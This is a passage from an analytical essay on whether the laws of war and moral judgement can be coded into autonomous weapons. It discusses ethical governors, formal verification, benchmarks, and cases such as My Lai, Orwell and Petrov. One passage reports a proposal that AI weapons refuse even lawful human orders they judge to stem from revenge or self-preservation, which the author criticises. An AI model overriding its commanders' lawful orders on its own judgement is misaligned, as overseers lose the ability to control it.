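The governor's prototype contained a ban on attacking hospitals, but the legal rule is conditional, which makes it harder to code than it looks. Under Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack. But under Article 19, a hospital can lose its protection if people use it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and the protection ends only if the warning goes unheeded.

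A flat ban omits this exception. An army may be stricter than the law, and many people would prefer that. But suppose fighters on a hospital roof are firing mortars at a column of refugees. Under the treaty, a commander could warn the hospital, wait, and then attack the mortars if the expected harm to patients was not excessive. Software with the flat ban would block the attack however long she waited. If its log recorded only "protected site", a later investigator might believe the law had forbidden the attack.

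A programmer could try to code the exception as well:

**the hospital loses protection only if H and W and T and U**

Here H means that someone is using the hospital for harmful acts outside its humanitarian duties, W that the attacker has given a warning, T that a reasonable time has passed, and U that the warning has gone unheeded. A computer can easily measure the time since the warning, but whether that time is reasonable depends on factors such as how many patients can't walk. A radio log can show that somebody sent a warning, but not that a doctor heard it.

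The greatest danger is in defining H. A programmer might define it as "armed men inside the building". But under Article 19, the presence of wounded soldiers, or of small arms taken from them and not yet handed in, is expressly not a harmful act. The code could therefore remove protection from a hospital that the treaty still protects, such as one treating 30 soldiers with their rifles stacked in a corridor. The flat ban also departs from the law, by forbidding some lawful attacks, but this exception is far worse for the patients because it permits unlawful ones. Until someone can code H reliably, it is probably sensible to keep the ban and refer any exception to a person.

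### Three later designs

Later designs draw the line between computation and human evaluation in different places. The most ambitious comes from Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a position paper from 2022. It follows the targeting cycle, the sequence in which commanders analyse their goals, study targets, compare weapons, assign them, carry out the attack and assess the result. The design attaches legal tests to these steps. The software would check that a target is military while it studies targets, test proportionality while it compares weapons, and repeat the tests until nobody can recall the weapon. With IH for incidental harm to civilians, MA for military advantage and p for the limit, an attack is proportionate if:

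**IH / MA ≤ p**

The two officers at the bakery used this test with p = 1. In the design, human annotators numerically score possible results of attacks, and a model learns to predict scores for new results. The software multiplies each score by the probability of that result to get expected values. Learned components handle perception and prediction, while explicit rules apply the legal tests, so an inspector can see which test an attack failed.

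Kwik and colleagues accept that the learned components will be hard to explain. They argue that this matters less than it would if the legal tests were hard to explain, because lawyers often describe assessments of harm and advantage as qualitative and subjective anyway. This is only partly convincing, because an investigator can still ask a commander for the reasons behind a subjective judgement. The software could show that a ratio of 0.95 is below the limit of 1, but the 0.95 would come from a neural network whose reasons are hard to recover.

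The result also depends on who the annotators are. If the two officers at the bakery were the only annotators, their average score for the advantage would be 19.5. The ratio would be 20 / 19.5, or about 1.03, and the software would forbid the strike. If a third annotator agreed with the first officer, the average would rise to 21, the ratio would fall to about 0.95, and the software would allow the same strike. A trained model would typically predict a score close to these averages, so its output would not show that the annotators had disagreed.

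A small error in the paper shows how hard it is, even for specialists, to translate legal rules into formulas. Its formula for Article 57(3) selects the first of two targets if their military advantages are similar and attacking the first endangers civilians less. Otherwise it selects the second. The treaty rule doesn't apply when the advantages are very different, but the formula still selects the second target, even if it offers less advantage and attacking it endangers civilians more. The paper describes the rule correctly in its text and presents the framework as exploratory. According to the paper, telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, but telling military from civilian aircraft should be feasible sooner.

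The design from the Naval Postgraduate School, an American military university, is less ambitious. Brutzman and colleagues represent a mission as a flow chart of goals. Each goal has three exits, for success, final failure and an imminent breach of an ethical constraint. The third exit can lead to a different goal or make the robot consult a human commander before using lethal force. Before launch, software checks whether the vehicles can carry out the goals and whether any route through the chart would violate a constraint. The team has tested earlier versions of its ideas at sea with underwater robots.

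People still have to write the plan and decide which priority takes precedence when two conflict. They also describe, in text and diagrams outside the formal model, what counts as success or as an imminent breach. The design could therefore guarantee that a robot stops and asks when it recognises a hospital, but it assumes the robot can recognise one. It doesn't calculate whether civilian harm is excessive.

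*Law at the Speed of AI* proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture in November 2026. It keeps the legal standard in ordinary language and pairs it with a coded clause that need not mean the same thing. In the paper's example, a contract requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", and the paired code makes the agent call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy. For the drone, an officer could keep the whole hospital rule in ordinary language and pair it with code that stops any attack within 200 metres of a hospital and contacts a legal adviser.

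Coded clauses suit limits such as those on area, time and permissions. For a standard that depends on context, the drafters can name an evaluator, which may be a person, an AI model or a combination. An action that satisfies the code but seems to breach the standard can go to a person before it happens. The paper allows software to inform judgements of distinction and proportionality, but leaves the commander and the legal officer to make them.

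This avoids treating "reasonable" as a number. But unless the drafters have also switched on the evaluator, the coded clause alone governs what the machine does, and the ordinary-language wording prevails only in a later dispute. That order works well enough for cinema tickets, because a court can award compensation, but a later ruling does little to protect people in a hospital. The paper also acknowledges that the coded clauses don't limit anything their author left out.

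| Design | What the software computes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting-cycle framework | Forecasts, scores for harm and advantage, and all the legal tests | Goals, the limit p, and the annotators' scores |
| Naval Postgraduate School missions | Whether any route through the plan violates a constraint | The plan, its priorities, and the meaning of each constraint |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Limits on area, time, target class and permissions | The standards in ordinary language, and the judgements of distinction and proportionality |

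### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a certain property. In one method, model checking, a computer searches all the states that the model can reach. Suppose a drone may fire only if the target is inside the mission area, an officer has approved the attack, and there is no hospital within 200 metres. Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight combinations, and only one permits firing. The checker looks for any sequence of events, such as a lost radio link followed by a late approval, that would let the drone fire in one of the other seven. If there is none, the program is safe in that respect.

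Nallur (2020) explains in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that satisfying a constraint gives mathematical certainty that the system will never reach the forbidden state. Testing can't give that certainty, because 300 trials could easily miss a fault that appears only when three rare events coincide. A complete search of the model will find the fault if the model includes those events.

The proof guarantees that the program follows the rule only if its model of the world is accurate. If the map leaves out a clinic, the software can conclude that there is "no hospital within 200 metres" when there is one, and the verified program can fire. Suppose the drone proposes 1,000 attacks that are too close to hospitals, and its detector misses the hospital in 1% of cases. If the other conditions for firing are met, about 10 of those attacks will go ahead even though the proof is valid.

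A proof also can't show that the programmer translated the law correctly. Both the flat ban on attacking hospitals and the exception for "armed men inside the building" could pass verification, because the checker only compares the program with the programmer's statement of the rule. Someone who knows the treaty has to compare that statement with Articles 18 and 19.

Nallur describes a 2016 project that used model checking on the planning software of an autonomous aircraft. The check verified that the software would choose a plan that violated no ethical concerns or, if every plan violated some, the plan that violated the fewest. Nallur objects that this approach assumes a single context that the designers foresaw, which makes it unsuitable for changing surroundings. Somebody also had to list the concerns and decide how to count violations before the software could compare plans.

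The choice of logical language can also cause problems. Brutzman and colleagues first used Prolog, but abandoned it because some questions might have had no guaranteed answer. Its replacement, OWL, treats a missing fact as unknown, not false, and doesn't assume that two names refer to two different things. As a result, it sometimes infers that two separate items in a mission are the same item. For example, it could treat two drones in a plan as one. The researchers acknowledge this and have been exploring another tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* also acknowledges that its claims to prevent some failures "by construction" still need a formal specification and proof.

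### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical performance

A proof doesn't establish that its inputs are accurate, so developers have to test them. DARPA's ASIMOV programme focuses on testing, and DARPA states that the programme isn't developing autonomous systems or algorithms for them. Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. DARPA announced the contracts in December 2024, so the work should finish around the end of 2026.

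One published benchmark, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), probably comes from the ASIMOV programme. Researchers from the companies Kitware and Duality helped write it, and Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV. The benchmark starts with the five principles the American military uses for responsible AI, including reliability and traceability, and breaks them down into 135 things a simulator can measure. Diller, Barnes and colleagues applied it to a simulated quadcopter that searches an area and reports what it finds, such as a mobile radar.

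Each measurement has an "ethical difficulty" of up to 100. In a vehicle-recognition example, the difficulty rises with rain, fog, altitude and the number of hours from noon. The drone passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the frames where the vehicle is in view, and a confidence of just over 0.35 counts as a detection. These settings are value choices like those in the drone's original classifier, but they are written in a table that a user can change. The simulator can also replace the drone's vision with perfect information. If the drone still makes the mistake, testers know the fault lies in its reasoning.

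The score has to be read together with its confidence, because a system can score higher by failing a measurement. In Diller and colleagues' worked example, a system's score is the lowest difficulty among the measurements it passes. In the first run it passes three measurements, with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. In the second run it fails the easiest one, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67%. The average is a score of 40 with 83% confidence. A system that passed everything both times would score only 30, so a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the system that failed. The researchers point out this effect and chose the method to record successes and failures separately.

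A benchmark like this could be very useful for rules that depend on recognising objects, because the simulator contains the right answer, such as whether there is a truck in the fog. Before scoring a system on the strike beside the bakery, a tester would have to decide which of the two officers was right.

### Is the law a system of rules?

Some lawyers and engineers see the law of armed conflict as largely a system of rules that suits automation when the inputs are good. Kwik and colleagues point out that armed forces already build legal tests into a fixed procedure, and that legal scholars have drawn flow charts of it. They argue that if a staff officer can follow the chart, a program could in theory do the same. On this view, the software doesn't need to understand the law as long as its attacks comply with it.

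This position is strongest when planners choose a mission that avoids the difficult evaluations. Kwik and colleagues note that a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects may still be lawful if its designers intend it for use underwater. Where only military objects are present, the proportionality test does not apply. An underwater weapon far from shipping lanes may need little more than checks of position and object type. But the assumption that no civilians are present is also an input, and it becomes false if a fishing boat enters the area.

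Other writers hold that the law cannot be reduced to an algorithm. Nallur concluded in 2020 that no known ethical governor could judge whether a response was proportional, and considered distinction fundamentally difficult to assess as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that standards such as reasonableness are hard to reduce to rules, although it favours automating a great deal. Both are persuasive about the limits of explicit rules, since nobody has produced a formula for "excessive" that doesn't require someone to make the same judgement when choosing its settings.

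They are less persuasive about what a machine could ever do. A learned model might predict how most commanders would decide a case without anyone writing the rule down, and an army could test those predictions against commanders' actual decisions. In clear cases, such as destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry, close agreement would be good evidence that the model worked. In cases like the bakery, a correct prediction would show only what most commanders would decide, and a commander who disagreed with them could still be acting lawfully.

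## What happens when the right act departs from the rules?

The two officers at the bakery disagreed because the law was vague. In other cases the rules are clear, a program could apply them correctly, and the result still seems wrong. A soldier may then depart from an order, from the rules of engagement, from the law, or from the assumptions behind a machine's output. Coded constraints can support some of these departures and rule out others. A weapon programmed with the law of armed conflict could refuse an order to shoot villagers, for instance, but the same programming would not make it spare an enemy soldier whom the law allows it to kill.

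### A pilot at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American infantry killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a small scout helicopter overhead. The Army's own inquiry, led by General William Peers, described his actions in a chapter reproduced by Famous Trials. Thompson landed beside a ditch full of dead and wounded villagers and asked a sergeant about helping them. The sergeant answered that the only way was to kill them. Thompson thought he was joking, but after he took off, his crew chief saw a sergeant shooting into the ditch.

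Later the crew saw American soldiers approaching a bunker with women and children inside. Thompson landed again and told his two crewmen to fire on the soldiers if the soldiers fired on the villagers. He asked a lieutenant, who outranked him, to help get the people out, and the lieutenant said a hand grenade was the only way. Thompson told him to keep his men where they were, walked to the bunker himself and beckoned the people out. He then persuaded the pilot of a larger helicopter to land and fly them to safety. In *Hugh Thompson*, his own account of the day, Thompson remembered nine or ten people, while the inquiry put the number at 12 to 16.

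Larry Colburn, one of Thompson's gunners, told HistoryNet that he pointed his gun at the ground, exchanged waves with one of the American soldiers, and did not know whether he would have fired. He said he had tried many times to correct the popular story that the gunners held the soldiers at gunpoint while Thompson stopped the massacre. Most of the killing was already over by then. Thompson identified the lieutenant at the bunker as William Calley, but the inquiry thought he had probably met the leader of another platoon there.

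Thompson departed from his reconnaissance mission and defied a superior officer, but the law supported him. Armies differ in how much freedom they give soldiers to disobey orders. According to Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while Germany also requires orders to respect human dignity and be of use to the service.

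Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a weapon unable to attack anyone it had identified as a civilian would improve on soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders but can also carry them out. This is a strong argument for coded prohibitions, provided the weapon identifies civilians correctly.

But a weapon like that would only have held its fire. Colburn estimated that about a third of the soldiers took part in the killing, and said that none of the others tried to stop it. By doing nothing, the others met the requirement that Arkin's governor imposes. None of the governor's rules calls for what Thompson did. An army would also have good reason to forbid a weapon to fire on its own side, especially after the Patriot shootdowns, which would rule out the order Thompson gave his crew.

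### The man holding up his trousers

The philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories about soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot. Philosophers call this the case of the naked soldier. In the best-known story, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell let him go. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes his explanation that such a man is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

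Orwell wrote that the trousers were only part of the reason he didn't shoot, though people often tell this as a story of pure mercy. He also wrote that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed a running man at a hundred yards.

Orwell broke no law by holding fire. Walzer accepts that the rules of war let soldiers kill an enemy who is taking a bath or smoking a cigarette. Shany and Shereshevsky stress that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. If Orwell's commander had ordered his men to fire on sight, Orwell would have disobeyed the order without breaking the law.

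### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when satellites reported an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov correctly suspected a false alarm.

The decision to launch a counterattack was not Petrov's, although people often say he refused to launch one. An account held by the National Security Archive describes his job as alerting his superiors, and Petrov recalled that all he had to do was reach for the phone. Akarinohon's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that, according to Russia's mission to the United Nations, retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. Nobody can therefore be sure how close the world came to war that night. Petrov said he was neither rewarded nor punished, although in some versions of the story he was disgraced.

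Petrov departed from the warning system's assumption that these satellite readings meant missiles. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The computer could count them, but it had no rule that so small a number made an attack less likely.

Petrov's one success is weak evidence that officers should distrust their instruments. He is famous because the alarm was false. If the missiles had been real, his delay would have taken up some of the few minutes his superiors had.

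### An order that lets people die

Orwell and Petrov both chose restraint, but sometimes the right way to depart from the rules is to use force. In a passage Heller quotes, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who defends mercy in war, grants that mercy may be inappropriate towards a genocidal militia about to commit a massacre.

Suppose such a militia has locked 60 villagers in a barn, and five of its men are unloading fuel from a truck some way off. The officer's drone is overhead with its one missile. An inhabited house stands 80 metres from the truck. The militiamen are lawful targets, and the blast would probably not reach the house or the barn, so the law would let her fire. But her rules of engagement forbid missile strikes within 100 metres of an inhabited house unless headquarters approves, and the radio link to headquarters is down. If she follows the rules, the militia will probably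 burn the barn with the villagers inside.

The case is invented, and a careful drafter might have prevented the problem. Rules of engagement often let soldiers defend people under attack. But these rules lack such an exception, and the officer has no time to get one.

Departures from the law itself are harder to defend. The usual philosophical example is a soldier who illegally shoots a dying man to end his agony. Several soldiers testified to "mercy" killings of badly wounded villagers at My Lai. Members of one platoon helped to kill five or six wounded people to end their misery, without giving them medical aid. These killings are a good reason to leave exceptions out of a coded ban on killing the wounded, even if a philosopher can describe a case in which breaking it would be kind.

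| Case | What the person departs from | Does the law allow the act? | Effect on the use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson at the bunker | His mission and a superior's plan | Yes | Prevents a killing, with force in reserve |
| Orwell's half-dressed soldier | Any order to fire on sight | Yes | Less force |
| Petrov | The warning system's assumptions | Not a targeting decision | Less risk of force |
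| The barn | Rules of engagement | Yes | More force |
| Killing the wounded | The law | No | More force |

### What a checker does with Orwell's soldier

Suppose a robot with a rifle stands in Orwell's place, and a constraint checker like the ethical governor examines the attack it proposes. The software might hold these statements:

- the target is an enemy soldier, with a certainty of 0.97 against a threshold of 0.90: **true**;
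- he has surrendered, or is too badly wounded to fight: **false**;
- he is outside the mission area or near a protected site: **false**;
- the shot is likely to harm a civilian: **false**;
- the orders say "engage enemy soldiers on the opposing trench line": **true**.

The robot has identified the man as a lawful target, no prohibition applies and an obligation holds, so the checker permits the shot. If the planning software proposes every permitted attack, as it did in Arkin's demonstrations, the man dies. The law only permitted killing him, but the order and the software's default made it close to a duty. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that machines will do this on a larger scale, using all the force the law permits against every lawful target.

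A programmer could add a rule against attacking a soldier who is half-dressed and has no weapon in his hands. The checker would then spare the soldier Orwell chose not to shoot, but the rule soon runs into problems when the scene changes slightly.

| Change to the scene | What the new rule does | What a thoughtful soldier might do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blocks the shot | Hold fire |
| He is running to a machine gun to fire on a patrol | Blocks the shot | Fire |
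| He is fully dressed and sitting in the sun, rifle beside him | Allows the shot | Perhaps hold fire |
| He is carrying an order to shell a village | Blocks the shot | Probably fire |
| Twenty half-dressed men charge, with pistols in their belts | Blocks every shot | Fire |

Orwell supposed the man was carrying a message to an officer, so the fourth row changes only the message's content. In the last row, the enemy has learned about the rule and is exploiting it.

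The third row resembles another of Walzer's stories. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They debated whether to shoot, then scared him away. Their sergeant told them they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller uses the sergeant's objection to show that sparing an enemy can endanger one's own side. An exception for soldiers at rest would therefore be wrong in some cases too, and even people at the scene might disagree about which ones.

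### Writing more exceptions

The programmer can respond by adding exceptions to the rules, which works well for familiar cases. The law of armed conflict developed partly in this way. It permits attacks on combatants but makes exceptions for those who surrender or parachute from a damaged aircraft. These situations recur, and an observer can often recognise them.

Fixing a rule to handle an unusual case tends to create the need for another fix. If the programmer adds "unless he is running towards a weapon", that exception also covers a man running to the trench latrine when it is next to the machine gun. She could add "and intends to use it", but the software would then need a rule for inferring intention from the way a man runs, and that rule would have its own doubtful cases.

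Immanuel Kant pointed out in 1781 that a rule can't settle whether a particular case falls under it. If we write a second rule for applying the first, we need a third for applying the second, and so on. At some point somebody has to judge for themselves whether the rule applies to the case.

A program can still act despite this regress, because the programmer's last line settles every remaining case. People also stop looking for rules without consulting a further rule, but they can stop at a different point in each case, after looking at the man and the latrine. That difference counts against written rules, but it doesn't rule out a machine acquiring a similar skill through training.

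The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways. A short rule can cover most of these, so nobody would need to write a million exceptions. But two exceptions that are sensible separately can conflict, and testers will see only a small fraction of the combinations. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) makes the related argument that existing law is too coarse to serve as a program, even where people agree on its principles.

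Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken part of their argument. They see few signs that states plan to build one, and they warn that a machine that imitates people might also pick up fear or vengefulness. They add that its acts of mercy would follow a script.

### A general clause

Human drafters often avoid long lists by adding a general clause, such as "unless the result would be unreasonable". It works because a person reads it and thinks about the case. In software, it might look like this:

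**attack only if the rules permit it and unreasonable(scene) is false**

A programmer still has to write the function that decides what counts as "unreasonable". If she uses a list of cases, she is back to writing exceptions. She could instead train a model on scenes that people have labelled, but then the clause is only as good as the model's handling of scenes unlike its examples. Like Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, the clause has an open texture, meaning that its wording doesn't settle every case, and writing it into a program doesn't change that.

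A clause that gave a weapon real freedom to depart from its rules would make it less predictable. Bellaby distinguishes an autonomous weapon, which works without supervision but within its programming, from a weapon that could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. He thinks the second kind would be too unpredictable for military use. If an army codes constraints into a weapon to make it predictable, letting the weapon set them aside whenever it sees fit would defeat that purpose.

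Grimal and Pollard are more optimistic. They propose that a future artificial intelligence should check human orders and refuse an order, even a lawful one, if it comes from a human flaw such as revenge or self-preservation. They compare this to an anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's mistake, but note that a faulty one led to the grounding of Boeing's whole 737 Max fleet.

The comparison with an anti-stall system is weak, because that system measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and no sensor measures revenge. Self-preservation is an even stranger reason to refuse an order. A patrol that calls for help under fire is trying to preserve itself, and its request may be proper. A program could flag such an order for review, but a rule that rejected it could get the patrol killed.

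### Holding fire when unsure

Another common proposal is that the weapon should hold fire whenever its confidence is low. This is a sensible default for doubts about who someone is, and it is consistent with the law's rule on doubtful civilian status. But it wouldn't have saved Orwell's soldier, because the checker put the probability that he was an enemy combatant at 97%, and he was one. Although Orwell was also sure of this, he doubted whether to shoot a man in that condition, and the software had no variable for that kind of doubt.

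The default might still work if the software could detect that a scene was unusual. If unarmed, half-dressed men rarely appeared in the training data, an alarm for unfamiliar scenes might stop the shot. The restraint would be accidental, since a man in an unfamiliar raincoat might set off the same alarm, but he would also survive. This is an advantage when the right act is to show more restraint than the rules require, because the weapon doesn't have to understand why it should hold fire.

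At the barn, the default fails. Suppose the software is only 70% sure that the five men are about to burn the villagers. With invented figures, the expected losses are:

- if the drone holds fire, 0.7 × 60 = 42 villagers die;
- if the drone fires, there is a 30% chance that it kills five innocent men, so 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 wrongful deaths.

Here, the cautious-sounding rule "hold fire when unsure" leads to far more deaths of innocent people. Adding an exception for imminent massacres would help in this case, but the software would then have to recognise one.

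The arithmetic can't replace the default on its own either. If the chance of a massacre were only 10%, holding fire would still have the higher expected loss, at 6 deaths against 4.5 for firing. The program would then kill five men who were probably delivering fuel for a generator, unless it also contained Haque's minimum standard of evidence. The officer at the barn therefore needs both good evidence and a willingness to act, neither of which a default provides.

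My Lai shows that people can die because a bystander with the right values fails to intervene. Thompson's first response was to report what he saw and ask for help. If he had stopped there, the people in the bunker would probably have died.

### Handing unusual cases to a person

The remaining proposal is to let software handle ordinary cases and send unusual ones to a human. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give people the role of "fail-safe actor", along with roles concerning accountability and moral agency. Petrov was in effect a fail-safe actor, since the warning reached him before it reached anyone with the authority to respond.

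Much depends on how well the software selects the cases. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and its rules give the wrong answer in ten of them. A detector catches 90% of these exceptional cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the ordinary ones. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Sent to a person | Left to the software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
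| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

At five minutes each, the officer can review all 109 cases in about nine hours, and the detector misses only one exceptional case. But about eleven of every twelve alarms are false, and once she notices this she may start to dismiss them quickly. Suppose she recognises six of the nine real exceptions and wrongly changes the software's answer in five ordinary cases. The detector's one miss, her three misses and her five new errors make nine mistakes in total, compared with ten if there had been no handover.

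Handover may still be worthwhile. The officer's mistakes might be less serious than the ones she prevents, and she could do much better if she were well rested and had good information. But we can infer little about the final result from a 90% detection rate, and making the detector more sensitive may not help much. If it caught all ten exceptions but raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary cases, she would receive about 510 cases, with one real exception in every 51.

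The detection rate is doubtful because testers can measure it only on exceptions they have thought of or collected. A detector trained on half-dressed soldiers and old tanks on plinths may catch nine in ten of those but almost none of the exceptions nobody has imagined.

The person must also receive enough information about the scene to judge it. Thompson could radio only the lower of two gunships. Its crew relayed his messages to the higher gunship, which relayed them to the ground commanders. He asked for medical help for wounded villagers, but the message that reached the task force commander described eight or nine enemy with military equipment, and the commander sent soldiers to collect the equipment. Colburn recalled that when Thompson's crew returned to wounded people they had marked with smoke, the people were dead.

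Digital History's *Reports of the Incident*, from the same Army inquiry, concludes that his later complaint had also been toned down by the time it reached two generals, though it still included the allegation of indiscriminate killing. One of the generals said he had understood that civilians were caught in crossfire.

A weapon that sends an officer only the words "anomalous target, confirm engagement" may repeat this failure. She needs the video, the rule that applied, the feature that triggered the alarm, and time to consider them. Engineers can arrange much of this, but the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that working with such systems can change people's ability to choose and act. An officer who sees a countdown beside a recommended answer has less room to think than one who sees only the scene.

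Sometimes nobody is available, as at the barn, where the radio link to headquarters had failed. An enemy will try to jam the link to a drone. The software then needs a default while it waits, and if that default is to hold fire, the villagers are no better off.

### The freedom not to fire

One objection would remain even if the rules had a perfect set of exceptions. Leveringhaus argued in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) that such weapons replace human agency with artificial agency. He accepts that a robot carries out a targeting decision that people made when they programmed it. But he objects that using the robot removes the chance to change that decision at the last moment, as a soldier can when he sees the man in his sights and chooses not to shoot. A robot that has selected a target within its category will carry out its program.

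Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, considers the objection that combatants have no right to be spared by their enemies, so a robot that kills them does them no wrong. He replies that an act can be permissible without being desirable, and that pity is sometimes a good reason not to kill.

Another objection is that modern weapons have already separated soldiers from their victims. A pilot who bombs from 15,000 feet never sees anyone holding up his trousers. Leveringhaus answers that the pilot still has to decide to press the button. But he accepts that if a person has almost no chance to intervene, many existing weapons are nearly as troubling as autonomous ones.

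The last objection is that other goods may outweigh human agency, and he largely accepts it. If autonomous weapons saved a great many lives, an army might be justified in using them. He concludes only that the benefit would have to be large and that defenders of the weapons must prove it. This modest conclusion seems about as strong as the argument can support.

Shany and Shereshevsky value choice more broadly. They think it matters that the outcome stays open, even if a soldier spares someone on a whim. This seems to go too far. A robot that spared one target in ten at random would also keep the outcome open, but hardly anyone would call it humane. Orwell's restraint is attractive because he noticed something about the man and responded to it.

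Heller doubts that such restraint is common enough to matter. He cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90% of soldiers fired when they were legally entitled to. Some of the other 10% may have held back out of fear rather than mercy. He adds that a spared enemy may kill later, and that if enough soldiers refused to fire, their side would lose, which would be bad for a country defending itself.

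His more serious reply is that the freedom to break rules allows wrong acts as well as right ones. The soldiers at My Lai were as free as Thompson to depart from what the law and their training required. Using only American testimony, the Army's inquiry put the dead at at least 175 to 200, and the Army's criminal investigators estimated 347 in the hamlet alone. How often soldiers do such things is a separate question, but anyone defending the freedom to break rules has to account for the villagers killed in the ditch as well as those Thompson rescued from the bunker.

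An army could try to preserve a soldier's freedom not to kill while removing the freedom to kill unlawfully. The soldier would decide whether to fire, and software would block unlawful shots but never require a lawful one. Orwell could still lower his rifle, but a soldier aiming at someone the software had identified as a civilian would be unable to fire. Leveringhaus's argument does not count against this design, because it concerns the freedom not to kill.

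Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, objects that stopping people from breaking the law doesn't make them comply with it. A soldier whose weapon blocks an unlawful shot has not chosen to obey. This is probably right, and it matters in practice because soldiers might come to assume that any shot the weapon allows is lawful. For the villager, though, survival matters more than whether the soldier deserves credit.

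The officer at the barn would be worse off with such software if it also enforced her rules of engagement, since it would block a strike that the law allows. A general power to override it would help her, but would also help an officer who wanted to kill villagers. The army could instead let her override only the 100-metre rule and record her reasons when she does, while letting no one override the ban on attacking people identified as civilians. This would work at the barn unless the software mistook the militiamen for farmers.

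## Can moral judgement be written down at all?

The officer at the barn needed an override because nobody had written an exception for her case. A programmer could add that exception afterwards, and another after the next unforeseen case. If the list of exceptions would eventually be complete, the half-dressed soldier and the tank on a plinth show only that programmers need more time. Philosophers discuss whether a set of stated principles can capture moral judgement completely, a question they call codifiability.

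### The argument against a complete list

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that no such set exists and that machines therefore can't judge morally:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

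Many objections to autonomous weapons stop applying as the technology improves. For example, the objection that a drone confuses hoes with rifles no longer holds once the drone can tell them apart. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would hold for every future machine. They grant that either premise may be false, but if both are true, no amount of engineering will make them false.

The premise about machines relies on a familiar view of programming, in which a computer follows step-by-step instructions and so can do only what its programmer can spell out.

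The premise about morality draws on several philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote down what virtue requires, following the text mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Each version of the rule for Orwell's soldier failed this way when the scene changed. But a few failures don't prove that every attempt must fail, and McDowell offered his claim as one an unprejudiced reader should find plausible, not as one he had proved.

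Jonathan Dancy goes further with moral particularism, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it, or not matter at all, in another. A superior's order usually gives a soldier a reason to act, but an order to shoot the villagers in the ditch gives him none. A defender of principles will answer that the real principle was "obey lawful orders". A particularist expects this principle to fail too, perhaps when a soldier is lawfully ordered to shoot the man holding up his trousers.

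Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI research, attacked the assumption that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour by following formal rules. He thought skilled people rely on tacit knowledge that they could never list. The officer who noticed washing on a line could explain afterwards that it suggested a family, but she probably couldn't state a rule that had made her look at the washing and ignore the colour of the door.

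One can accept the premise without being a particularist, because many defenders of moral rules also think that applying them takes judgement. John Stuart Mill accepted that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the best set of rules for a society, grants that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination. W. D. Ross drew up a short list of basic duties, but when two of them conflict, he could only advise studying the situation until one seems weightier. A program could store Ross's list in a few lines, but the list would include both the officer's duty to protect the patrols and her duty not to harm the family in the house, without ranking them.

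Madock (2024) observes in *Robot warfare* that this part of the case consists mostly of showing how many ethicists agree. Their agreement is decent evidence that written rules aren't enough for people, but much weaker evidence about computers, which most of these philosophers weren't discussing. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a rifle also takes judgement that no written rule supplies, and image classifiers do it reasonably well.

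### What learned systems do to the argument

The philosopher John Danaher attacked the premise about machines, arguing that a programmer needn't give a system any moral principles. She can give it a large set of cases and a statistical method for finding patterns in them, and let it derive its own principles. For the drone, she might collect 50,000 scenes with the verdicts of thoughtful officers and train a network until its answers matched theirs. Danaher added that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in a computer, again without having to state any principles.

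Language models, now in everyday use, have made this reply much stronger. They apply words like "cruel" and "unreasonable" to situations nobody listed for them, without having been given definitions. How reliably they do so is a separate, empirical question. But they plainly do things that no programmer could have spelled out, which would be impossible if the view behind the premise were correct.

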